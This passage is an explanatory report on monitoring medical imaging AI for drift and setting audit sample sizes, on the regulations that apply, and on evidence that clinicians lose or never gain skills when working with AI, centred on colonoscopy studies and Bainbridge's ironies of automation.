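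Thresholds often need resetting when the software is used on current patients. In a Google study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the company's mammography AI silently at two London screening services, with thresholds set using mammograms from about 2016. After roughly two weeks in 2023, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. New thresholds lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10.0%. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out that most screening studies test an algorithm at one site on one manufacturer's machine, so a published threshold may not suit a hospital with different equipment.

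Staff training covers which patients the tool is for, what it detects and where it tends to fail. A nodule detector, for instance, might miss nodules next to the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that staff practise overriding wrong results on a system with no real patients. In a hypothetical case from its guidance, a radiographer notices bleeding on a child's head CT but tells nobody, assuming that the triage software will flag it. The software is only for adults, so the child waits hours for a report. Training only the radiologists would not have prevented this delay, because it was the radiographer who misunderstood what the software covered.

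### How drift happens

Drift can occur without any change to the AI's code. A new scanner may produce sharper images than the ones in the training data, or a new referral route may bring in sicker patients.

The best-documented case comes from mammography. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) found that an AI system's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. The Royal College of Radiologists says it reached nearly 50%. The study was retrospective, so no women were recalled because of the increase, although the College describes it as something a clinical team noticed in live use. With a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, the AI would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers screening had found.

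Another case from the Royal College of Radiologists involved an update to software that measures lung nodules. An internal audit compared the old and new versions on the same chest CTs. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. The College doesn't name the product or give the number of scans. The comparison also couldn't show which version was right, because that requires a person to measure the nodules, which nobody does any more in the hypothetical department described earlier.

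Some changes show up in statistics that are easy to collect, such as the percentage of scans the AI flags, the time it takes, or how often radiologists disagree with it. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a rise in the disagreement rate from 3% to 8% between audits, which would prompt a review of those cases. A tripled recall rate would be obvious within days. But a modest loss of sensitivity hardly affects the number of flags when disease is rare. If 2% of patients have the disease and specificity is 90%, a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90% lowers the share of scans flagged from 11.7% to 11.6%. Kelly and colleagues saw far larger swings from week to week, only because different women came for screening.

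### How many scans an audit needs

To detect a smaller change, the department has to audit the AI against the right answers. Suppose that sensitivity was 95% in local testing and the department wants to know whether it has fallen to 90%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, in a one-sided test because it is looking only for a fall, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula gives the number of patients with the disease that it needs:

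n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 149

In the normal distribution, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 0.842 to the 80%. The department needs about 150 positive cases. The AI would miss seven or eight of them at its old sensitivity and 15 at the new one, so the department would raise the alarm at about 12 or 13 misses.

Those 150 cases are hard to collect because a random sample contains mostly healthy patients. At 2% prevalence, the department must audit 150 ÷ 0.02, or about 7,500 examinations. If each takes two minutes, that is 250 hours, or more than six weeks of one radiologist's time. A department that does 50,000 such examinations a year and audits 5% of them would need three years. During that time, a fall to 90% would mean about 150 more missed cases.

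The number of examinations needed depends heavily on prevalence and on the size of the fall in sensitivity. At 10% prevalence, 1,500 examinations would be enough. The department would need about 19,000 in the screening programme that Kelly and colleagues studied, which found cancer in 0.79% of women. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 80% would take only about 22 positive cases, or 1,100 examinations at 2% prevalence. Small departments can therefore detect a large fall, but probably not a slow decline unless they pool their data.

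When AI reports normal X-rays alone, the department can no longer audit it in the usual way, by comparing its results with radiologists' reports. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal. Checking this sample finds the most dangerous errors but saves little effort. With the same 2% prevalence and 90% specificity, the department would still have to check about 7,100 cleared X-rays to detect the same fall in sensitivity.

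A cheaper option is to keep 150 known positive scans and run them through the AI every month. This would detect a faulty update, but not drift from new patients or a new scanner, because the stored scans never change.

### Deciding what the image really shows

An audit needs a reference standard, meaning an answer that the department treats as correct. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome, and accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging when those are unavailable. Most scans have neither of the preferred standards, since patients with normal-looking chest X-rays, for example, don't get biopsies.

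Audits usually fall back on the radiologist's report to check the AI. In the College's example audit, software searches the reports for mentions of a collapsed lung, and an expert reviews the cases where the report and the AI's output differ. If neither the radiologist nor the AI identified a collapsed lung, the audit counts the AI as correct, so it cannot find cases that both missed. Once the AI is in live use, the radiologist has usually seen its output before writing the report, so automation bias will make the report match the AI's output more often.

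For tracking change over time, the College accepts a less thorough method that doesn't establish the right answer, as long as the department uses the same method each time. This works only if the radiologists' behaviour also stays the same. A falling disagreement rate could mean that the AI has improved or that the radiologists have stopped challenging it. The College recognises that human performance can drift, but an audit that measures only disagreement doesn't show whether the AI or the radiologists have changed.

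**Biopsies** are more reliable for cancers, but they depend on somebody suspecting a cancer first. Suppose that the AI flags 90 of 100 patients with cancer, a true sensitivity of 90%, and radiologists find five of the ten it missed. Biopsies then confirm 95 cancers, and the AI appears to have a sensitivity of 90 out of 95, or 95%. If the radiologists lose some of their skill and find only one of the ten, biopsies confirm 91 cancers and the AI's apparent sensitivity rises to 99%, even though the software has not changed.

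**Follow-up** reveals some of the cancers that everyone missed. Kelly and colleagues tested an AI on past mammograms and found that its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers found by screening, but 54.1% when they also counted those that appeared within 39 months. The first human readers scored 43.7% on the broader measure. This measure overstates mistakes, because some of the later tumours were probably invisible or absent at the first screening. It also takes more than three years to obtain, by which time the hospital may have replaced the software. Follow-up also can't reveal that a small collapsed lung was missed if it has healed by itself.

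**A second AI** can check a commercial product's answer immediately. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of models that independently examine each head CT for bleeding. The more of them that agree with the commercial product, the more confidence a radiologist can have in its answer. The researchers tested the method on 2,919 scans, and it needs no access to the product's inner workings. It could direct radiologists to the doubtful cases and make audits much more efficient. But models trained on similar scans may make the same mistakes, so agreement doesn't prove the answer is right, and when the models disagree, someone still has to look at the scan.

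For most findings, then, the best practical standard is to have a radiologist, or preferably several, read a random sample without seeing the AI's answer. The American College of Radiology comes close to requiring this ability by saying that a qualified user of an AI tool should be a physician trained to provide the same service without it. But radiologists complete this training once, and the document includes no test of whether they can still do the task after five years of letting software do it.

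### Incidents, updates and withdrawal

Investigating an incident means reconstructing what happened to one patient. If a cancer turns up in someone whose scan the AI cleared, the investigators need the original images, the AI's software version and threshold, and a record of what the radiologist saw. They then have to decide whether the cancer was visible on those images. This is a reading task, and it is difficult because they already know the answer. The Royal College of Radiologists wants staff to report near misses as well as injuries, both to the hospital and to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), rather than rely on the vendor to report them. Nash and colleagues warn that faulty medical devices are typically underreported, so a lack of reports isn't evidence that a device is safe.

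The simplest check after an update is to run the old and new versions on the same scans, as in the nodule audit, and have a radiologist judge the cases where they disagree. The American College of Radiology also recommends further training after each new version. Medical physicists watch for changes in the scanners, because an engineer who upgrades a scanner may not know that an AI system depends on its images.

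Withdrawing an AI tool is easier if the department has planned for it. The American College of Radiology advises practices to decide beforehand who may switch a tool off, and to consider defining when that person must do so, such as after a marked loss of accuracy in children. Staff also need a procedure for working without the tool. This is straightforward for triage software, because radiologists can go back to reading scans in the old order. If AI took over a task completely years ago, the procedure will work only if enough people can still do that task.

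### The head CT example

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework for human oversight that shows how these tasks might fit together. It grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields. One of their worked examples is a tool that marks suspected bleeding on head CTs, gives a probability and moves urgent scans up the worklist. They divide the oversight into three layers:

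- **Real-time oversight:** the reporting radiologist compares each AI result with the images, the patient's history and earlier scans, and overrides it if it is wrong.
- **Systemic oversight:** senior radiologists and safety staff look at many cases together, weekly or monthly, for changes in alert rates, clusters of overrides and repeated incidents. They can restrict the tool, have it retrained or suspend it.
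- **Compliance oversight:** regulators and compliance officers compare the tool's use with its approval and the law, and can order changes or withdraw its certification.

Suppose the tool keeps mistaking the normal after-effects of brain surgery for fresh bleeding. A radiologist overrides it for one patient and reports the error. The safety team finds 15 similar cases that month, stops using the tool for patients who have had surgery, and tells the vendor. If the problem also affects other hospitals, the regulator can act. The safety team needed the radiologists' reports to find this pattern, which no single radiologist would have seen.

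This dependence is also the weak point, because many of the signals in the systemic layer, such as overrides and discrepancy reports, come from radiologists who noticed an error. If they stop noticing, the safety team's dashboard will show fewer problems even if the errors continue. Gaube and colleagues include a senior radiologist who audits decisions, which would help if that person reads some scans without the AI. They also list automation bias among the risks, but their example is a completed template that they haven't tested in a hospital.

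### What departments actually do

Monitoring appears to fall well short of what is advised, though there are few good figures. Beger and colleagues cite research finding that most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure for sustained monitoring. Fang and colleagues report that radiology AI commonly goes unmonitored after deployment. Where monitoring exists, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes it as often manual and ad hoc, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

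Even a hospital with its own AI team may be late to focus on monitoring. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report that their group at the Mayo Clinic has released 17 algorithms into radiology practice since it began in 2019, but has only recently put more effort into monitoring them. They found few published accounts of practical experience to learn from.

AuntMinnieEurope's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment* reports that only 29% of those who deploy medical AI consider themselves familiar with the EU's requirements for medical devices and for monitoring them after they go on sale.

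The American College of Radiology runs a recognition scheme, ARCH-AI, and a registry, Assess-AI, which collects data on how AI tools perform in practice. According to AHRA, an association of imaging managers, ARCH-AI recognises departments that attest to having governance, testing and monitoring in place. Recognition therefore relies on self-reporting. A formal accreditation programme is in development, and AuntMinnie's *Quality management needed for successful use of imaging AI* gives spring 2027 as the expected approval date.

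### What the rules require

In the United States, most of this work is voluntary. The American College of Radiology states that its practice parameter is educational and doesn't set a legal standard of care. The FDA mainly regulates manufacturers, who must supply instructions that explain what a tool is for and how it performed in testing. The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates, which lets the manufacturer change the software within set limits without a new application. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but no general FDA rule requires them to audit an AI tool's accuracy.

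British law requires somewhat more record-keeping. Since October 2024, providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year they installed it. Manufacturers must by law monitor their products on the market. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance on local audits is advisory and lets each department choose its sample sizes.

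The EU's AI Act will go further. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, which include hospitals, to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

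These duties do not yet apply to radiology. The Digital Omnibus amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. Most diagnostic imaging software is a medical device that needs such approval, so the later date should apply. The European Medical Journal's *Ethical AI in Radiology* reports that the proposed amendments would also remove the direct duty of providers and deployers to teach their staff about AI in general. Beger and colleagues note that deployers of high-risk systems would still have to train the people who oversee those systems.

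Article 26 comes closer than the American and British rules to protecting the skill that audits depend on, because it legally requires the people who oversee AI to be competent. But it doesn't define competence for a radiologist or specify how often a hospital should check it. A hospital could probably comply by showing that a radiologist has a training certificate, even if that radiologist had not read a scan without AI for years.

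## How clinicians lose or never gain a skill

A training certificate shows that a radiologist could once read scans without AI. Her current ability depends on how much she has practised since and how quickly the skill fades without practice. Psychologists have measured this fading for many skills outside medicine, and doctors have recently begun to measure it in colonoscopy. The evidence from radiology is more limited, and much of it is self-reported by clinicians.

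### How people learn to read images

An experienced radiologist often notices a tumour before she can explain what drew her eye to it. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) describes how medical training gradually turns textbook definitions of disease into perceptual habits, which direct a doctor's attention before she starts to reason. To form these habits, a trainee needs to see many cases, because the same disease looks different in different patients. She also has to commit to an answer for each case and then find out whether it was right.

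Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that people acquire a skill by attempting, failing and revising, and that looking at finished work is no substitute. A scan with the nodules already marked is finished work, so it teaches a trainee what those nodules look like but gives her no practice at finding them. Richardson and colleagues make this argument about learning in general and did not test it on radiologists.

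Colonoscopy gives some idea of how many cases a trainee needs. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that put the number of procedures needed for adequate detection at 325 in men and 539 in women. Women have fewer adenomas, which may explain the difference. If doctors find an adenoma in about 30% of men and 23% of women, either number of procedures would include very roughly 100 to 120 patients with an adenoma.

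Disease is much rarer in screening mammography. If a trainee also needed to see 100 cancers, and 0.6% of mammograms showed one, she would have to read almost 17,000 mammograms. The real number may be quite different, but at that prevalence any skill that depends on seeing cancers takes a long time to build.

Feedback is also slow in radiology. A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may not hear about it for years, if ever. AI could give faster feedback by showing a trainee its marks as soon as she has committed to her own reading. But if the marks are wrong and nobody corrects them, the result is mis-skilling.

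### How skills fade without practice

A 1998 meta-analysis by the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues covered 53 studies in which people learned a task, stopped practising and later took a test. The longer people went without practice, the more skill they lost. After more than a year, the average person's performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, which would put them below roughly 92% of people who had just finished training. People lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks that demanded accuracy than at tasks that demanded speed.

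Reading a scan is a mental task that demands accuracy, so these results suggest that the skill is vulnerable to decay. The risk is probably smaller for experienced radiologists, who have practised for years, than for people in such experiments, who have usually practised for hours or weeks. Those people also stop practising completely, whereas radiologists who work with AI still look at scans every day.

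Airline pilots are a closer comparison because they are experts who supervise a machine. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

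Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call aviation the best-established template for deskilling, but it is hard to apply to radiology. Pilots using automation kept their skill at scanning instruments but not at recognising that one had failed, and searching a chest CT resembles both tasks. Aviation studies also disagree about whether manual flying skills survive. A team of colonoscopy researchers cites a 2016 study as evidence that too much automation weakened them.

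Handing work to a tool does not always weaken the user's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a study in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and lost more of it over three years.

One possible explanation is that a student with a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do, while a driver with satellite navigation no longer plans the route. By this analogy, software that measures a nodule the radiologist has found would be more like a calculator, and software that decides whether there is a nodule would be more like satellite navigation. The analogy fails if radiologists learn to interpret nodules partly by measuring them by hand.

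### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy. During the examination, software analyses the camera's video and marks anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall. The endoscopist, the doctor who operates the camera, decides whether to remove it. This is an augmentation task, much like reading a mammogram that software has marked. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

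Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then turned on or off automatically according to the date, so endoscopists could not choose when to use it. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give staff time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

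| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | – |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | – |
| Patients with cancer | 6 | 8 | – |

In procedures done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after AI was introduced. If the two groups of patients were comparable, the endoscopists found no adenoma in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

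A comment in the same journal, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review that described the experiments with wrong mammogram ratings, looked for direct evidence of deskilling from AI and found it only in this study.

### Objections to the study

Margondai and colleagues summarise the main criticisms. The patients before and after were different, the study did not report withdrawal times, it included only 19 endoscopists, and its secondary outcomes did not fall significantly.

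The known differences between the patients cannot explain much of the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but in 14.8% of younger ones. Even if the share of older patients had dropped by ten percentage points, the detection rate would have fallen by only about two points. The second group also included more men, which should have raised the rate. But the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

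A more serious problem is that the centres became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a confounder. Patients from the waiting list may have been healthier, or the endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers could not check for hurrying because they had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

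Something besides deskilling may also have changed. The detection rate with AI on was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same endoscopists achieved before they had any AI. If the software helps and the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, one might expect the rate to have risen. The difference could be due to chance, though.

Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the endoscopists got worse and the software made up for only half of the loss. If so, many trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because they compared it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. The three detection rates are consistent with either explanation.

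The objection about secondary outcomes is weaker than it seems. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by 20%, about the same relative drop as in the detection rate, and the change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). Endoscopists found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, no less often than before, but they found only about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to rule out a large change. The results are compatible with endoscopists missing mainly the less dangerous adenomas, which would still be a loss of skill but would harm fewer patients.

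The study had only 19 endoscopists, and the five women among them accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may partly explain why the women's higher rate fell further, but it cannot explain why the rate fell for the whole group.

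The journal later printed several letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), along with a reply from three of the study's researchers. They wrote that the study was designed to generate hypotheses rather than reach definitive conclusions, and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They did not address the patient mix, the withdrawal times or the secondary outcomes, although the original paper had listed the first two among its limitations.

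### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen and colleagues published a prospective trial in June 2026. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had performed more. The trial measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

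| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they were using it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The less experienced group's rate was higher at the end, but the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed very few of the final colonoscopies. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for who performed each examination. Among the experienced endoscopists, three got worse and three got better.

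This trial neither confirms nor refutes the Polish result. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, so a loss that large is unlikely to have occurred in Norway, though a smaller one could have. At the lower end of the interval, the experienced endoscopists' rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%.

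The two studies also tested endoscopists at different times. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. On average, the experienced Norwegians did their final colonoscopies about four months after the ones they did with AI, so a short-lived loss could have disappeared by then. Because of this gap, Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary.

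The Norwegian study also counted only polyps of 5 mm or larger, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. If AI makes endoscopists overlook mainly small growths, the fall in detection would appear in the Polish results but not in the Norwegian ones.

The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also have relied on the software too little to become dependent on it. The software did not improve their detection, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

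Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after a centre introduced the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls the result a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because the endoscopists may have improved with experience over the study's three years. A loss of skill caused by AI could have cancelled out part of that improvement without anyone noticing.

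### A lost skill or a changed habit

The speed of the Polish decline is a reason to doubt that the endoscopists forgot how to find adenomas. In the period the study analysed, they performed an average of only 39 colonoscopies each with AI, and almost as many without it. People with decades of practice are unlikely to lose a skill that quickly. Budzyń and colleagues rule out a natural decline over time on the grounds that such experienced endoscopists' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument counts against rapid skill loss from AI.

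It seems more likely that they searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues similarly propose that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when deciding without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If such habits carry over to days when the AI is off, detection would fall quickly and might also recover quickly.

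Van de Sande and colleagues suggest a third possibility, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably marks polyps, endoscopists may spend less effort on watching the video and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish study could not test this because it did not measure most of the tasks that might have improved.

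Under all three explanations, a clinician would miss the same adenoma on a day without AI, so a one-day test can't tell them apart. They differ in how long the problem would last. A careless habit might correct itself within weeks of switching the software off, while a lost skill would need retraining. A hospital would therefore have to leave the software off for several months and see whether detection recovered by itself.

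### Evidence from radiology and radiation oncology

*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Insights into Imaging, January 2025) studied eight radiology residents as they scored how badly COVID-19 had damaged patients' lungs on 150 chest X-rays. They worked without AI, with AI on request and with AI always visible. When they could choose, they asked for the AI about 70% of the time. Their scores were more accurate with AI, and they generally resisted its larger errors.

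This resistance is evidence about automation bias, although the study treated it as resilience to deskilling. A resident who rejects a wrong score today may still become worse at scoring X-rays alone after a year of AI support. To find out, researchers would have to test residents' unaided scoring before and after that year, and compare them with similar residents who had not used AI.

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed staff for a year in radiation oncology rather than radiology. Staff in this specialty treat cancer with radiation, and plan each treatment so that the tumour receives a high dose and healthy organs a low one. A hospital system with five sites introduced software that drafts these plans for clinicians to review and adjust. The researchers worked with 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, eight administrators and seven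 dosimetrists, who specialise in drafting the plans. They conducted 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud.

With the software, planning became 15% faster, the plans improved, and clinicians reported more confidence. After a few months, however, some of them began to worry. One said, "My intuition is rusting", and admitted to approving plans too quickly. In another remark, a clinician reported having no idea why the AI had suggested something but accepting it anyway. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' manual skills atrophied while the usual performance figures looked good.

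These remarks deserve attention because experienced people are describing their own work. But interviews and think-aloud sessions do not measure whether, or by how much, clinicians' unaided plans have become worse. Approving too quickly is also a sign of automation bias or time pressure, and a clinician who does it may still be able to draft an excellent plan by hand. The researchers also changed the software during the year, adding a display of what colleagues had decided and why, so the later observations were of a modified tool.

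Clinicians' self-reports could overstate or understate deskilling, because some may mistake unease about a new tool for a loss of ability and others may not notice that they have lost ability. Ehsan and colleagues cite research in which people who used AI felt that they were improving while they became dependent on it.

Reviews of AI-induced deskilling have mostly collected concerns. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 papers found through a systematic search. These were six interview studies, 13 reviews, two opinion pieces and one essay. The three papers on radiology were all interview studies. The review identifies 17 concerns, involving skills such as physical examination, clinical judgement and communication with patients. The list is a useful guide to what researchers should measure, but the number of concerns is weak evidence of how often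 deskilling happens.

Germenis summarises another review, by Heudel and colleagues, which attributes deskilling to practising less, handing over mental work and monitoring tasks instead of doing them. Heudel and colleagues also apply the term to moral and social abilities, which would be harder to test than polyp detection. Germenis adds that as medicine divides diseases into new molecular subtypes and risk groups, a doctor may keep every skill she learned but find that her skills no longer match the categories she has to work with. A test without AI would not reveal this problem.

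### Trainees who never learn

Never-skilling is harder to measure than deskilling because the trainee's performance does not decline from an earlier level. Suppose that trainees who learn without AI improve from finding 60% of nodules to finding 85% over two years, while trainees who learn with AI improve from 60% to 75% when tested without it. A department that tested only the second group, before and after training, would see an improvement of 15 percentage points and might conclude that the training had worked. It would have to test the first group too to discover that the trainees who learned with AI finished 10 points lower.

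The Norwegian trial has this limitation because it had no comparison group of similar endoscopists who learned without AI over the same period. Its less experienced endoscopists did not get worse after using AI, but their final colonoscopies took place on average 17 months after those in the first phase, long enough for ordinary practice to have improved their detection. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. All seven had done at least 100 before the trial, so they had learned the basics without AI. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about doctors who start using AI partway through training, but much less informative about those who have it from their first day.

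The best evidence that never-skilling can happen comes from education. Richardson and colleagues cite a study in which students with unrestricted access to an AI tool did better than their peers while they had it, and worse once they had to work without it. Richardson and colleagues think this happens when the tool attempts and revises the work for students, and need not happen if students still do that themselves. Schoolwork is quite different from reading scans, but medical studies of never-skilling need the same kind of comparison with a group that had no access.

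In medicine, the idea that AI can keep trainees from gaining a skill still depends mainly on arguments about how training works. Natali and colleagues, who call this "upskilling inhibition", note that trainees normally take on harder cases and more independence gradually, under supervision. If AI supplies the answer at each stage, they may finish training without having made many difficult decisions themselves. Germenis cites a similar warning from Oettl and colleagues that trainees who work with AI too early may never acquire the foundations. These arguments are plausible, but they don't establish how much unaided practice is enough. A trainee who reads half her scans without AI might learn nearly as much as one who reads all of them without it.

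### Which tasks the evidence covers

Both colonoscopy studies concern augmentation tasks, specifically detection with marks on the image. They are most relevant to radiologists who search mammograms or chest CTs with the AI's marks visible from the start. The radiation oncology study is closer to report drafting, since clinicians edited a complete first version, but it provides reports of lost skill rather than measurements. None of these studies provides much evidence about radiologists who read each scan before opening the AI's output, though these radiologists seem less likely to lose skill.

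The risk of deskilling may be greater for replacement tasks than the colonoscopy results suggest. The Polish endoscopists still performed every examination, and did almost half of them without AI. When software measures every nodule, a radiologist gets no practice at measuring, which is closer to the complete disuse in Arthur and colleagues' meta-analysis. A trainee who joins that department won't learn to measure nodules there unless someone sets aside time to teach her. Whether she also becomes worse at interpreting them needs testing.

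Software that clears normal scans replaces only part of radiologists' reading, because they still read the rest. The risk of deskilling comes from the changed mix of cases they see. Neither colonoscopy study provides evidence on this risk, because the software did not determine which patients the endoscopists saw.

Maintenance tasks require some skills that many radiologists never had, such as the statistics needed to detect drift, and it is unclear whether departments will teach them. Deskilling or never-skilling in everyday work would also affect audits and incident investigations. Mis-skilling could affect them too, because a radiologist who had learned a wrong pattern from the AI might mark the same error as correct when auditing the AI's output.

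## How skill loss lets AI errors through

Losing a skill harms patients mainly when the AI makes a mistake that a more practised radiologist would have noticed. The number of mistakes that get past her depends on the AI's accuracy and on her catch rate, the share of its errors that she notices and corrects:

errors that reach the patient = AI errors × (1 − catch rate)

### How a better AI can bring no gain

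The table applies the formula to 100 patients who each have a lung nodule. The numbers are invented.

| | Nodules the AI misses | Catch rate | Nodules the radiologist catches | Nodules nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| After radiologists lose skill | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| After the AI improves and they lose more | 5 | 20% | 1 | 4 |

In the last row, the AI misses half as many nodules as it did at first, but radiologists let through 80% of its misses instead of 40%, so patients are no better off. A department that tracked only the AI's sensitivity would record an improvement from 90% to 95%.

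Radiologists could catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves. They get less practice if their department gives a better AI more of the work. Errors also become rarer. If 2% of scans show a nodule, an AI that misses 10% of them makes one error in every 500 scans, and an AI that misses 5% makes one in every 1,000. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would then encounter a miss every four weeks instead of every two. Her trust in the AI grows over those weeks, mostly with good reason. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot if the improved AI now finds the obvious nodules it used to miss.

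Of these changes, only the lack of practice is deskilling. The others can lower the catch rate even when a radiologist's skills are intact. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, for example, readers found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used the AI than when they read without it. The colonoscopy studies measured how much doctors find without AI, which is related to the catch rate but distinct from it.

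### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, drawing on earlier research, gave the first full statement of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which a human operator watches automatic controls and takes over when they fail. She observed that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including dealing with breakdowns.

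Operators who have only watched the controls for months lose the fine timing that manual control needs. But when they have to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could provide this knowledge, which develops through use and feedback. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained through manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills.

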